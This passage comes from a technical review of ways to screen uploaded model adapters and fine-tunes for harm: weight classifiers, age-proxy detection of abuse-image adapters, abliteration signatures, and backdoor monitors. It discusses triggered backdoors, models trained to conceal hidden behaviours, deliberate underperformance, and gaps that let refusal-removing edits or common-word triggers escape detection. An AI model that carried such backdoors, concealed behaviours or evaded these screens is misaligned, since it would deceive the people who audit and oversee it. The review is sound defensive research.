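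The difference also disappeared when Altaf compared sets of left singular vectors instead of whole updates. The first real run overlapped with the control by 0.27 and with the other real run by 0.28. One reason is that an update and its exact opposite have the same singular vectors apart from their signs, which are partly arbitrary because σuvᵀ and σ(−u)(−v)ᵀ are the same matrix. If one adapter made a model refuse more and another applied the reverse change, a detector that compared only the left vectors and ignored their signs could not tell the adapters apart.

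### Whether the classifier detected harm or DPO

Paul made every benign adapter with supervised training and most of the harmful ones with DPO. The classifier could therefore separate the two groups by detecting DPO, an ordinary method that developers also use to make models safer.

The training method itself affects the spectrum of an adapter's update. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for eight language models on the same mathematics problems, using both supervised training and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Reinforcement learning concentrated the spectrum at every learning rate they tried, while supervised training spread it out at intermediate learning rates. They then changed one ingredient at a time to get from one method to the other,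 and traced the difference to a single step that is unrelated to what the model is learning. In that step, the reinforcement learning algorithm subtracts the average reward for a group of answers.

*Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) studied reinforcement learning and DPO, which Liu and colleagues had not covered. Across 12 combinations of model, method and data, preference training strengthened a small group of leading directions. In Altaf's experiments, changing the method from supervised training on instructions to DPO nearly halved the stable rank, from 0.097 to 0.053. Swapping half the preferences, which removes the preference signal, hardly changed the DPO result (0.055).

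Paul could have addressed this by including benign DPO adapters trained on the same harmlessness pairs with the raters' original preferences. Without them, the comparison between benign and harmful adapters gives little evidence about harm. Comparing the two inverted groups avoids this problem, but it relies on the tiny test and the repeated data.

### From weight scores to behaviour

Paul also checked whether the flagged adapters behaved badly, which most weight-only studies leave out. Paul tested them on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and used the safety classifier Llama Guard to judge the responses. The inverted-harmlessness adapters complied with an average of 26.6 percent of the instructions, against 11.2 percent for the benign ones. When Paul checked a sample of the verdicts with GPT-4o, the difference was somewhat smaller, at 11.3 percentage points. Compliance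 rose with the length of training and levelled off between 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

The inverted-helpfulness adapters complied with 15.3 percent of HEx-PHI prompts, only slightly more than the benign ones, but the weight classifier flagged them just as confidently. For a hub screening for harmful compliance, these flags would be close to false positives. The adapters may still be worse in other ways, since HEx-PHI doesn't measure helpfulness.

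Across the 24 benign and DPO adapters in this test, the rank correlation between the weight score and harmful compliance was 0.72, where 1 means the two orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. In practice, the score was a yes-or-no label rather than a measure of how harmful an adapter is, since the benign adapters scored about 0.001 and the DPO adapters about 0.999. A yes-or-no label could reach a correlation of 0.85 on this test if all fourteen DPO adapters complied more than all ten benign ones. Paul acknowledges that the correlation mostly reflects which side of the boundary an adapter falls on.

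Within the inverted-harmlessness group, the size of the update had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with compliance. Paul suggests that a hub could first identify the type of training and then use size to estimate severity. But longer training increased both size and compliance in these adapters, so size may only have reflected the number of training steps. Size would be less informative on a hub, where learning rates also vary.

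The classifier failed on the steering adapters. When Paul trained it on only DPO and benign adapters, it scored every steering adapter below every DPO adapter, for an AUROC of 0.00. This shows that the score learned from DPO had little to do with the intended behaviour, because even adapters meant to weaken refusals scored lower. As Paul describes it, the comparison is between two groups that are both supposed to be harmful, so it doesn't show how the steering adapters ranked against benign ones.

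The steering adapters also produced incoherent text at every strength Paul tried. Llama Guard marked 99.4 percent of their output as unsafe, but GPT-4o found nothing harmful in any of 300 responses. The failure may therefore be better evidence about damaged adapters than about working ones made by a different method. Paul recommends a separate detector for each known method, with an anomaly detector to catch the rest.

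### Why the left singular vector might identify a subject

Image adapters provide better evidence for reading direction. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, wanted to recognise adapters specialised in child sexual abuse material without producing any images. They work mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and started from a simple model of what a subject adapter has to do. It must respond to some cue in its input, and it must then add something to the image generator's internal state:

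ΔW = γwaᵀ

ΔWx = γ(aᵀx)w

Here a is the cue, w is the direction the adapter adds, and γ is the strength of the change. The product aᵀx is a single number that is large when the input x matches the cue. The change to the output lies along w for every input.

The singular value decomposition recovers w because the update has only one piece. Dividing each vector by its length gives:

γwaᵀ = (γ‖w‖‖a‖) · (w/‖w‖)(a/‖a‖)ᵀ

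For a positive γ, this already has the form σuvᵀ, so the left singular vector u₁ is w scaled to length 1, up to sign. With w = (3, 4), a = (1, 2, 2) and γ = 1, this is the rank-1 update from the previous section, which has singular value 15 and u₁ = (0.6, 0.8). Raising γ to 10 makes the singular value 150, and changing a to (2, 1, 2) alters which inputs activate the adapter, but neither change affects u₁.

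A real update also contains other pieces, E, so ΔW = γwaᵀ + E. Africa and colleagues prove that the sine of the angle between the leading vector u₁ and w is at most ε/(σ − ε), where σ is the singular value of the main piece and ε is the largest singular value of E. If ε is one fifth of σ, the limit is 0.25, or about 14 degrees. If ε is half of σ, the limit is 1, which rules out no angle. The method therefore depends on one change being clearly stronger than the others.

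LoRA's usual starting point, with B at zero and A filled with random numbers, A₀, gives another reason to prefer the left side. If the training signal for the full matrix is waᵀ, then after one step with learning rate η the update is:

B₁A₀ = −ηw(A₀ᵀA₀a)ᵀ

The vector w stays intact, while the random matrix A₀ distorts the cue. This derivation covers only the first training step, but Liu and colleagues observed a related pattern over whole training runs for language models. With the usual initialization, the left singular vectors generally rotated more than the right ones.

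### Results with a legal substitute

Researchers normally train a detector on examples of what it should find, but here those examples are illegal, or soon will be, in many places. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence did not take effect when the Act became law. The Act allows defences for work such as preventing or investigating crime.

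Africa and colleagues avoided the material entirely by using proxy supervision, training a detector on a harmless property related to the one of interest. The property they chose was the apparent age of faces in synthetic images. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) had already proposed inspecting adapters' parameters, among other methods that avoid generating prohibited images, and had called for controlled experiments.

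The main collection has 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator. Of these, 300 were trained on faces of children, youths or adults, and another 300 on particular groups of animals and plants. The rest were trained on birds, scenes, objects, textures or types of land seen from above. For each adapter, Africa and colleagues took u₁ from 16 matrices in the layers where the text prompt influences the image, and joined these vectors into a list of 12,480 numbers.

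On the 300 face adapters, a classifier distinguished the three age groups with an average AUROC of 0.993. On all 957 adapters and seven subjects, the average was 0.976, and it fell to 0.50 when the researchers shuffled the labels. For age, similar tests on two newer image generators, SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell, gave 0.987 and 0.978, although each generator needed its own detector. When the classifier had to choose one of the seven subjects, it was right about 76 percent of the time on average, and most of its errors came from confusing natural subjects such as birds and scenes.

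This experiment avoids the main weakness of Paul's design. Africa and colleagues randomly varied the rank, learning rate and optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) across adapters, so none of these could reveal the subject. Predicting each setting from u₁ gave AUROCs of 0.51, 0.55 and 0.43, about what guessing would give.

To find out which part of the update identifies the subject, they repeated the seven-subject test with other measurements:

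| Measurement | Numbers per adapter | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Three strongest left singular vectors | 37,440 | 0.985 |
| Strongest left singular vector, u₁ | 12,480 | 0.979 |
| Eight largest singular values per matrix | 128 | 0.959 |
| Average of the entries in ΔW | 12,480 | 0.872 |
| Frobenius norm of each matrix | 16 | 0.850 |
| Strongest right singular vector, v₁ | not given | 0.822 |

The first left singular vector, u₁, easily beat the right one, as the simple model predicts, and the second and third left vectors added little. But the singular values did almost as well as u₁ with about one percent as many numbers. The difference was only 0.02, so Africa and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that direction identifies the subject and magnitude does not.

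The singular values may have done so well partly because most of the subjects came from separate datasets. Photographs of textures differ from satellite images in many ways besides their subject, and any of these could affect the spectrum. A control experiment suggests that the source of the images helped u₁ as well. Birds appeared in two of the datasets, and a bird detector trained on both scored 0.957. When trained on one dataset and tested on birds from the other, it scored 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which was used for training. So u₁ does contain information about the subject itself, but a detector does noticeably worse when the images come from an unfamiliar source, as they would for most uploads to a hub.

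All the faces in the age test came from one dataset, so the test has no such shortcut, but it also cannot show how well the detector would recognise children in pictures from other sources.

Finer distinctions are harder, especially in language models. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network on the singular values and both sets of singular vectors of many adapters. The network predicted attributes of the training images with an AUROC of 0.90 for faces and 0.74 for birds. For Llama 3.2 3B adapters trained on text expressing particular emotions, it reached only 0.61. These attributes were narrower than "birds" or "textures", and the collections differed in other ways, but the results are a reason not to assume that success in identifying image subjects will carry over to detecting harmful compliance in chat models.

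### Mixed and unrelated adapters

A real adapter may be trained on several kinds of image. Africa and colleagues trained another 270 adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces, with 10 to 90 percent child faces. Although the original detector was trained only on unmixed adapters, its probability for "child" rose steadily with the share of child faces, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The probability passed 0.5 when the share was about 55 percent. A hub that wanted to detect smaller shares would need a lower threshold, which would also flag more harmless adapters.

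The detector also has to avoid confident predictions about adapters that have nothing to do with age. On 627 such adapters, the highest probability it gave to any of the three age groups averaged 0.367, compared with about 0.33 for complete uncertainty. The highest probability never exceeded 0.7, the level that Africa and colleagues count as confident. Finding no errors in 627 attempts is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.5 percent.

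They ran the same check on 100 adapters trained on photographs of people without age labels, and the detector again gave no confident answers. They take this as a sign that it responds to age and not just to faces. But the detector might instead work poorly on faces from outside its own dataset, as the bird detector did on unfamiliar birds. If it recognised age in general, it should have confidently labelled many of these adapters "adult", unless each was trained on people of different ages.

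Hubs could try to avoid proxies with unsupervised novelty detection, which flags any adapter that looks unlike known benign ones and needs no examples of the target. Africa and colleagues tested it by leaving out one type of adapter at a time and measuring how unusual that type looked compared with the rest. It worked for texture adapters (AUROC 0.96) and scene adapters (0.92), but did no better than guessing for age adapters (0.49).

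Novelty detection fails here because it measures how far an adapter is from the others, regardless of which differences matter. Benign adapters differ from one another in thousands of ways. Texture adapters stood out because they were far from everything else, but the face adapters were apparently no further from the rest than ordinary adapters are from each other. A supervised classifier can learn to ignore most of this variation and focus on the few combinations of numbers that change with age. Rane similarly explains why classifiers could identify an adapter's domain from its output when an earlier study's unlabelled clustering could not. The result is discouraging for Paul's proposed anomaly detector, because harmful training need not make an adapter look unusual overall.

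### What age can and cannot stand in for

The age experiments show that an adapter's weights can reveal the apparent age of the people in its training images, even when rank, learning rate and optimiser vary. This is relevant to detecting adapters trained to generate child sexual abuse material. A hub could calculate u₁ without generating an image or exposing a moderator to one. Africa and colleagues report that the signal survived several simple alterations to the file and remained partly visible when a trigger hid the subject.

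But an age detector cannot identify abuse material, because its result would be the same for an adapter trained on ordinary family portraits. A hub would also need a signal for sexual content and some way to combine the two. Africa and colleagues did not test that combination, even with a harmless substitute for the sexual content. An adapter trained on both properties may not look like the sum of two separate adapters. The leading vector captures only the strongest change in each matrix, which might reflect the sexual content, the children, the style of the images or some blend.

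The graded mixtures support a narrower claim than Africa and colleagues make when they call them direct evidence that a detector trained on a proxy generalises towards the real target. The mixtures range between adult faces and child faces, both of which the detector had already seen, and none is closer to abuse material than the original adapters were. Each adapter also contained one planned concept from a tidy dataset, while uploads to a hub often combine several. Africa and colleagues also caution that their results do not guarantee success on the real target.

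Only a test on real prohibited adapters could show how well the proxy works, but most researchers cannot lawfully possess them. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a power that would let ministers authorise organisations to possess such models for testing. An authorised body could run the detector on adapters that police have seized and compare its scores with those for harmless adapters depicting children.

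## Comparing an upload with its base model and with known harmful updates

The classifiers in the last two sections are trained on labelled adapters to learn a general rule. More simply, a hub could keep the weight updates of uploads it has already judged and check whether each new update resembles one of them. Antivirus programs similarly compare files with a list of known malware.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined the object to compare, which they call a task vector:

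τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

Here θ is a list of all the weights in a model, so τ is a single list of the entries in every ΔW. Adding the task vectors of two fine-tunes to the base produced a model that could do both tasks. Subtracting a task vector made the model worse at that task and had little effect on others. A task vector therefore contains much of what a fine-tune learned, which is the main reason to expect comparing two task vectors to be informative.

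The usual measure of resemblance is cosine similarity:

cos(τ₁, τ₂) = (τ₁ · τ₂) / (‖τ₁‖ ‖τ₂‖)

If τ₁ is (3, 4), its cosine is 1 with (6, 8), 0 with (4, −3) and −1 with (−3, −4). The cosine doesn't depend on an update's length, but its sign flips when the update is reversed, so this comparison can distinguish an update from its exact opposite, unlike a comparison of unsigned singular vectors.

### A screen built on a library of known updates

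The screen has four steps, and none of them runs the upload.

1. Find the base model, from the configuration file, the model card or the weights themselves.
2. Subtract the base weights. For an adapter, the product BA is already the difference.
3. Calculate the cosine between the result and every update in the library that has the same base. Updates to different base models are not comparable, even when the matrices have the same shape.
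4. If the closest match is a known harmful update and the cosine is above a threshold, flag the upload.

For adapters, step 3 is cheap because the program never has to multiply out BA. The top half of the cosine for one matrix is

⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩ = trace[(B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ)]

and for two rank-16 adapters both brackets are 16 by 16 matrices. Full fine-tunes are more awkward. At two bytes per weight, the task vector of a seven-billion-weight model takes up 14 gigabytes, so a library of 1,000 would need 14 terabytes unless the hub compressed them.

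*Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics*, from a project that makes open-source tools for examining edited models, compares 23 community versions of a small Google model. Two of the uploads matched almost exactly, with a cosine similarity of 0.99999 across the 345 weight arrays they changed, although neither credited the other. Another pair was identical. Separate training runs look much less alike. For instance, Altaf's two DPO runs on real preferences had a cosine similarity of 0.084.

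The gap between 0.084 and 0.99999 makes it easy to choose a threshold for recognising copies, but it also means that the screen recognises very little else. A new model trained for the same harmful purpose will have an update nearly perpendicular to the one in the library, and a threshold low enough to catch it would probably catch many harmless fine-tunes too.

A copy detector is still useful because people often re-upload models without safety training. A hub can find exact copies by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file. But as Messenger (2026) points out in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, a hash no longer matches once somebody converts the file to another format or quantises it. Subtraction can still detect a copy after format conversion, and sometimes after quantisation.

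### What breaks the subtraction

The worst error is subtracting the wrong base. Suppose an uploader fine-tuned the chat version of a model, but the hub subtracts the version from before chat training. The result is τ + D, where D is the change from the developer's chat training. If D is ten times as long as τ and perpendicular to it, the cosine between τ + D and τ is 1/√101, or about 0.10, and the hub would not recognise a known harmful update.

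The same mistake also creates false matches. Two unrelated uploads that both contain D would have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99. If a harmful update entered the library with the wrong base, the screen could flag every fine-tune of that chat model whose uploader made the same error.

Merging weakens the comparison less. An equal merge of two fine-tunes has the task vector ½τ₁ + ½τ₂. If τ₁ and τ₂ are perpendicular and equally long, the merge has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. An equal merge of four such fine-tunes has a cosine of 0.5 with each. If a harmful update is merged equally with a perpendicular benign one three times as long, the merge has a cosine of 0.32 with the harmful update. These values are all far above what independent training runs seem to produce, so a hub could catch simple merges by lowering the threshold.

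With a quantised upload, a rounding error three times as long as τ would also reduce the cosine with the original to 0.32. More seriously, two unrelated fine-tunes of one base have nearly the same weights, so quantising both with the same program will produce many of the same rounding errors, which could cause a false match. One remedy is to quantise the base in the same way before subtracting it, which leaves a difference only where fine-tuning moved a weight across a rounding boundary.

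Even ordinary 16-bit storage can erase a small update. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* examines two rank-2 adapters that their maker had merged into full models and stored in BF16, which has a relative precision of about 0.8 percent. The adapters changed the weights by only 0.05 and 0.09 percent on average, so most weights rounded back to their original values. The top two singular values of the weight changes left in the merged files accounted for only 63 and 77 percent of the squared total, and rounding noise made up the rest. Abliterlitics considers the merged models close to the base in behaviour too. If so, failing to flag them would matter little.

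A hub can still subtract the base model's weights from those of a full fine-tune, but knowing which parts of the model changed isn't enough to tell whether the upload is harmful. Four of the 23 uploads in *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics* changed the same 294 of the model's 719 weight arrays. Two of the four complied with far more harmful requests than the base did, and the other two with only slightly more. Another two uploads shared a set of 381 changed arrays, and only one of them removed any refusals.

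### Finding the base from the weights

Most uploads do not name their parent, so a hub that relied on declared bases could not screen them. Some declarations are also wrong. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a model's outputs carry traces of the order in which it saw its training data. The training order of the Pythia models is public, and one of them was labeled as trained on data with duplicates removed. The test showed no significant match with the order for that data but a very strong match with the order for the original data (p = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰), which suggests that the model on Hugging Face is mislabeled.

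Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, showed that a model's weights can reveal its ancestry. They treat a collection of models as points and look for the set of arrows with the lowest total score that gives every model except the original exactly one parent. The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which is the parent. They therefore used several properties of the weights, and reconstructed complex family trees without any labels. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) addresses the same problem for large language models.

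Finding the base model of a single upload is easier than reconstructing a whole tree of models. The hub can rule out most candidates by the number and shape of the upload's weight matrices, then subtract each remaining candidate's weights from the upload's and choose the candidate with the smallest difference. This should usually work because fine-tuning tends to change the weights only slightly. It would be less reliable after heavy retraining, or when the true base is a private model that the hub doesn't have.

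If the weights don't clearly show which model an upload came from, the hub can run the upload and compare its outputs with those of other models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that sends the same prompts to the upload, its suspected parent and a set of unrelated control models. If the upload's outputs match the suspected parent's significantly more often than they match any control's, the test classifies one model as descended from the other. The test needs only a modest number of prompts.

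It is hard to say how well any of these methods works on the uploads that matter most, those whose uploaders hide the base model. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the base-model field on Hugging Face as its ground truth and calls it the most reliable one. This is reasonable, but it limits the test to models whose uploaders filled in the field. Someone who hides a model's origin may also have changed the weights in ways that these uploaders did not.

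### The trace of refusal removal

One kind of harmful edit should be recognisable without a library, because the algebra determines what the difference looks like. Abliteration removes a direction associated with refusing from the matrices that write to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the edit as a projection. If r is the direction, scaled to length 1, then:

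W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W

ΔW = W′ − W = −rrᵀW = −r(Wᵀr)ᵀ

The last expression is a column multiplied by a row, so ΔW has rank one. Its only nonzero singular value is the length of Wᵀr, and the corresponding left singular vector is r, up to sign. The updates to all the matrices that the uploader edited share this left singular vector, while the right singular vector varies with W.

Suppose r is (0.6, 0.8) and two of the model's matrices are

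W₁ = [5 0; 0 5] and W₂ = [10 0; 0 0]

with semicolons separating the rows. The edits are

ΔW₁ = −[1.8 2.4; 2.4 3.2] and ΔW₂ = −[3.6 0; 4.8 0]

The two look unrelated, but every column in both is a multiple of (0.6, 0.8).

A hub that has the base model can test for this pattern without knowing r in advance. It computes the leading left singular vector u of one matrix's difference and checks whether the other edited matrices share it. It can then check whether −uuᵀW reproduces all of ΔW. An ordinary rank-1 adapter would almost certainly fail this last check, because training can give it any input direction and strength, whereas in a projection both are determined once r is fixed.

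Abliterlitics' comparison of Gemma 4 versions shows how often such a trace appears in real uploads, using ten full models whose makers said they had removed the safety training. In five of them, the changes were almost purely rank one, with the strongest direction accounting for at least 96 percent of the squared total in the average edited matrix. The upload with the fewest changes altered 12 of the model's 666 weight arrays. In the other five, the average share ranged from 94 percent down to 19 percent, and one of these had changes in nearly every array. The weight analysis took about two and a half hours on a CPU, or roughly 12 minutes per upload.

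So checking for the simple trace would identify about half of these uploads. The comparison doesn't show how many harmless uploads this check would flag, because every model in it was described as having its safety training removed. It also gives the rank of each edit but not whether r recurs across matrices, which is the more distinctive part of the prediction.

The companion study of 23 uploads gives some support for the algebra. Thirteen of them changed only the attention output or feed-forward output matrices, which write to the residual stream. PEFTGuard, which checks only the query and value matrices, would find no change in these models. One upload removed many refusals without changing any attention matrix, so a hub should check more than one type of matrix.

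More surprisingly, the cosine between the edits in any two of Abliterlitics' ten full models was close to zero, although the models started from the same base and had much the same purpose. If all the uploaders had removed the same direction, the edits would have been nearly identical wherever they overlapped. For two projections that remove r₁ and r₂ from the same matrix, the cosine between the edits is roughly (r₁ · r₂)², provided the matrix's output is not much larger in some directions than in others. A cosine of 0.06, the highest that Abliterlitics gives for one of the rank-one uploads, would mean that the two directions had a cosine of about 0.24. Matching a new abliterated model against a library of known ones would therefore have failed, even where the edit was a textbook projection, so the form of the edit is a better clue than its direction.

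But the form of the edit shows only that someone projected something out, not what they removed. One of the 23 uploads had the same kind of edit, made to stop the model from hedging on contested questions. That upload complied with 33.5 percent of harmful test requests, compared with 30.8 percent for the base model. A screen for projections could flag it as well, and a moderator would have to run the model to find out what the edit did.

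Removing refusals by fine-tuning leaves no such algebraic signature, and it may not leave a clear trace inside the running model either. Messenger tested 14 models by measuring the separation between each model's internal responses to harmful and harmless requests. The test took 10 to 40 seconds per model and classified ten of them correctly. One uncensored fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B passed, with internal responses as well separated as the official model's and in the same direction, but it had a compliance rate of 97 percent on 20 harmful requests.

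### Using singular vectors as monitors

When an upload matches no known harmful update, the difference between its weights and the base model's (ΔW) can still show what to examine. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) treats the strongest left singular vectors of ΔW as a list of behaviors the model may have learned. It takes the top 20 from the attention output matrix and the top 20 from the feed-forward output matrix in each layer. This step requires only the weights of the upload and its base.

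The remaining steps require running the model. As the model processes ordinary conversations, the monitor calculates the cosine between the model's internal activity at each token and each of the 40 vectors per layer, and records the highest and lowest values. When a later input produces a value outside the recorded range, the monitor flags the input and widens the range. The method assumes that a backdoor's direction is inactive in normal use and becomes active when the trigger appears.

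This design limits false positives. After n − 1 normal inputs, the chance that the next normal input sets a new high or low along a given direction is about 2/n. With t directions, the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1 percent after 256,000 inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models that comply with harmful requests only when a trigger is present:

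| How the backdoor was trained | Triggered conversations flagged | False positive rate on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four types of trigger | 100% for each | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, a fifth type with several triggers | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, three types | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |

These results are very good, but the paper's summary makes them look slightly better than they are, because it gives a range of 93 to 100 percent and leaves out the 66.7 percent. Zhong and Raghunathan think that result was poor because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared often in the ordinary conversations. The monitor did much better when they repeated the experiment with other words. Their explanation is plausible, but it exposes a weakness, because an attacker can choose a common word as a trigger.

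They also tested three models whose developers had tried to make them forget topics such as the Harry Potter books or hazardous biology. The monitor flagged between 36 and 95 percent of conversations on those topics, with false positive rates below 2 percent. The method seems to work better on backdoors with a fixed phrase than on broad changes in behaviour.

The experiment most relevant to a hub used public models. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had GPT-5.1 summarise the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each direction. About 5 percent of the directions in Qwen and Llama concerned refusals, compared with 1.6 percent in OLMo. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, while the others had one or two. In a separate test, Qwen used emoji in half its answers. All three models had directions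 for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. OLMo's training data, which is public, contained a small number of such prompts.

The method also missed the political content in OLMo's training data. This content made up between 1.7 and 3.7 percent of the data, but none of the directions reflected it. The summaries also depend on what people say to the model, so the monitor will miss a backdoor if none of the million conversations contains the trigger. The monitor is therefore much more useful to a company that runs a downloaded model for its customers than to a hub that has to screen a model before anyone has used it.

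Detection also still requires a base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan took singular vectors from the uploaded weights without subtracting the base weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

### Turning the difference into a description

Model diffing, the study of what fine-tuning changed in a model, has produced several tools that describe in words what is wrong with an upload. A moderator can't learn this from a flag or a singular vector. Most of these tools run the uploaded model. *CANARY* (2026) argues that raw weight differences are too noisy and high-dimensional to interpret without some guide to their meaning, so it compares the models' internal states instead.

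In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) run the base model and the fine-tune on 10,000 unrelated web texts, record both models' internal activity at the first five tokens, and average the difference. They then translate this average into words, and also add it to the fine-tune's activity to exaggerate whatever the training taught it. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", and adding the average made the model answer a request for a joke with a recipe.

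The tests of this method covered 33 fine-tunes of seven models, trained for purposes such as believing false facts or giving risky financial advice. An AI agent that saw the method's results and could send five prompts to both the fine-tune and its base identified the broad purpose in 91 percent of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. Using the pretrained model as the base instead of the chat version made no significant difference, so this comparison is less sensitive than cosine matching to the hub picking a slightly wrong base.

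The traces were so clear partly because the training data was so uniform. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agents' average grade fell below the level for identifying even the topic. Broad chat training left little or no trace. The training data for a typical upload may fall between the uniform data and the broad chat data, and the more varied it is, the less the method is likely to find.

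*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* tests a method on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours and extra training not to admit them. The method reduces each ΔW to its strongest singular direction, in the hope that this direction holds the behaviour and the weaker ones hold the concealment. It then loads the reduced update onto the base model and asks 15 questions designed to make the model confess to odd behaviour. An AI investigator with ten guesses identified the behaviour in 85 to 98 percent of attempts on models that had learned it from documents, but in only 18 to 38 percent on those that had learned it from example conversations. The difference may arise because documents describe the behaviour in words, so those models could already explain it before the concealment training.

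In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe how fine-tuning had changed it. They made 4,760 small fine-tunes, each with a favourite topic that appeared only after a secret three-digit code. They trained one adapter on 4,660 of these, to be attached to a fine-tune so that the model would name its topic when asked. On the 100 fine-tunes left out of training, Qwen3-4B's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The adapter did nearly as well with a kind of trigger that was not in its training data.

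An adapter that Goel and colleagues trained to name hidden topics was useless at summarising news stories that a model had learned, and one trained to summarise stories was useless at naming topics. When they trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 right. A moderator might therefore learn what a backdoor does but not how to set it off, which makes the finding harder to confirm.

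In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) addressed the lack of transfer by using more varied training examples. They trained their main adapter, for Llama 3.3 70B, on about 600 fine-tunes in six categories, including backdoors, harmful role-play and harmless quirks. On AuditBench, an investigator with this adapter found the hidden behaviour 59 percent of the time, against 53 percent with the next best tool. The investigator had ten guesses per model, as in the previous test.

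They also tested the adapter on nine models that behave normally in plain text but comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter's training examples included no ciphers. It made five guesses per model, and 57.8 percent of them identified the harmful compliance, with at least one correct guess for seven of the nine models. This is some of the better evidence that a tool can detect a kind of harmful training that was missing from its examples.

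The costs of these tools differ mainly in when a hub would have to pay them:

| Method | Once for each base model | For each upload |
|---|---|---|
| Library of task vectors | Store the known updates | Subtraction and cosines; the upload does not run |
| Zhong and Raghunathan | Nothing | One decomposition per matrix, then monitoring of every conversation |
| Minder and colleagues | Record the base on 10,000 short texts | The same texts, 20 exaggerated answers and an AI agent |
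| *SVD on Weight Differences* | Nothing | One decomposition per matrix, 15 questions and an AI investigator |
| Goel and colleagues | Train 4,660 fine-tunes and an adapter | One question |
| Shenoy and colleagues | Train about 600 fine-tunes and an adapter in two stages | A fixed set of questions and a summary |

A hub could justify training hundreds of fine-tunes for a base model with thousands of descendants, but probably not for one with five. Introspection adapters may also work poorly on small models. In Shenoy and colleagues' tests on the Qwen3 family, 77 percent of descriptions were correct for a model with 14 billion weights, compared with 38 percent for one with 0.6 billion.

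The larger obstacle is false positives. When a model has none of the behaviours from the training examples, the introspection adapter still tends to make it report one. Two models that deliberately underperformed on tests reported something of the kind in 33 percent of their answers, but other models that had learned no such behaviour did so in 15.8 percent of theirs. A researcher investigating one suspicious model can follow up several wrong leads, but a hub that put the same questions to every upload would collect a great many false reports from harmless models.

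## The case for running an upload before judging it

Some researchers prefer to examine what a model computes rather than its weights, because weights can cause harm only through what the model does with its inputs. Suppose an uploader can change only two of a model's weights. Each unit of change moves the model's internal state by 4 if made to the first weight and by 1 if made to the second. The updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the same size, but the first has four times the effect. The update (0, 4) has the same effect as (1, 0), even though it is four times as large and perpendicular to it.

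Altaf's randomised update kept all its singular values but ruined the model's arithmetic. The ten models that Abliterlitics compared had been edited for much the same purpose, but their edits were nearly perpendicular to one another.

A hub can easily run a chatbot to see whether it answers harmful requests, but in many places it is a crime to run an image generator to see whether it produces CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues, who work at MIT, Boston University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, call this problem "evaluation without generation". They set three requirements for a screening method. A hub must be able to apply it with only the base model and the adapter, without writing prompts, generating output or asking a person to review anything. It must use little enough computation to run on a large collection of adapters, and must reduce each one to a small set of numbers. Finally,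 it should respond to the prohibited content rather than to training settings such as rank or the quirks of a particular image collection.

### Gaussian probing

Their method, Gaussian probing, relies on how these image generators work. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture emerges. The screener loads the adapter into the base model, feeds in many arrays of random noise without a prompt, and runs 30 steps on each. At every step, the screener records the activity in one or more of the model's internal layers, and then averages the recordings:

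Φ(Δ) = (1/mT) Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(Δ; νⱼ)

Here Δ is the adapter's update, νⱼ is one of the m noise arrays, T is the number of steps, and Hₜ is the activity recorded at step t. A linear classifier trained on labelled adapters then classifies the average. With 1,024 arrays, the usual number in the first experiments, each adapter requires about 30,000 passes through the model.

The screener never produces a viewable image. Stable Diffusion builds a compressed form of the picture in steps, and a separate decoder turns it into pixels. Gaussian probing leaves out the decoder. This is a fairly narrow distinction, since the compressed picture is nearly finished by the last step, and a hub would need legal advice before relying on it. Suriyakumar and colleagues were cautious about a related idea, searching for the inputs that best separate harmful adapters from benign ones. Such a search might find inputs that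 produce CSAM, and the law might treat the search as an attempt to generate the material.

They justify the method with an approximation that holds for small updates:

H(Δ; ν) − H(0; ν) ≈ J(ν) vec(Δ)

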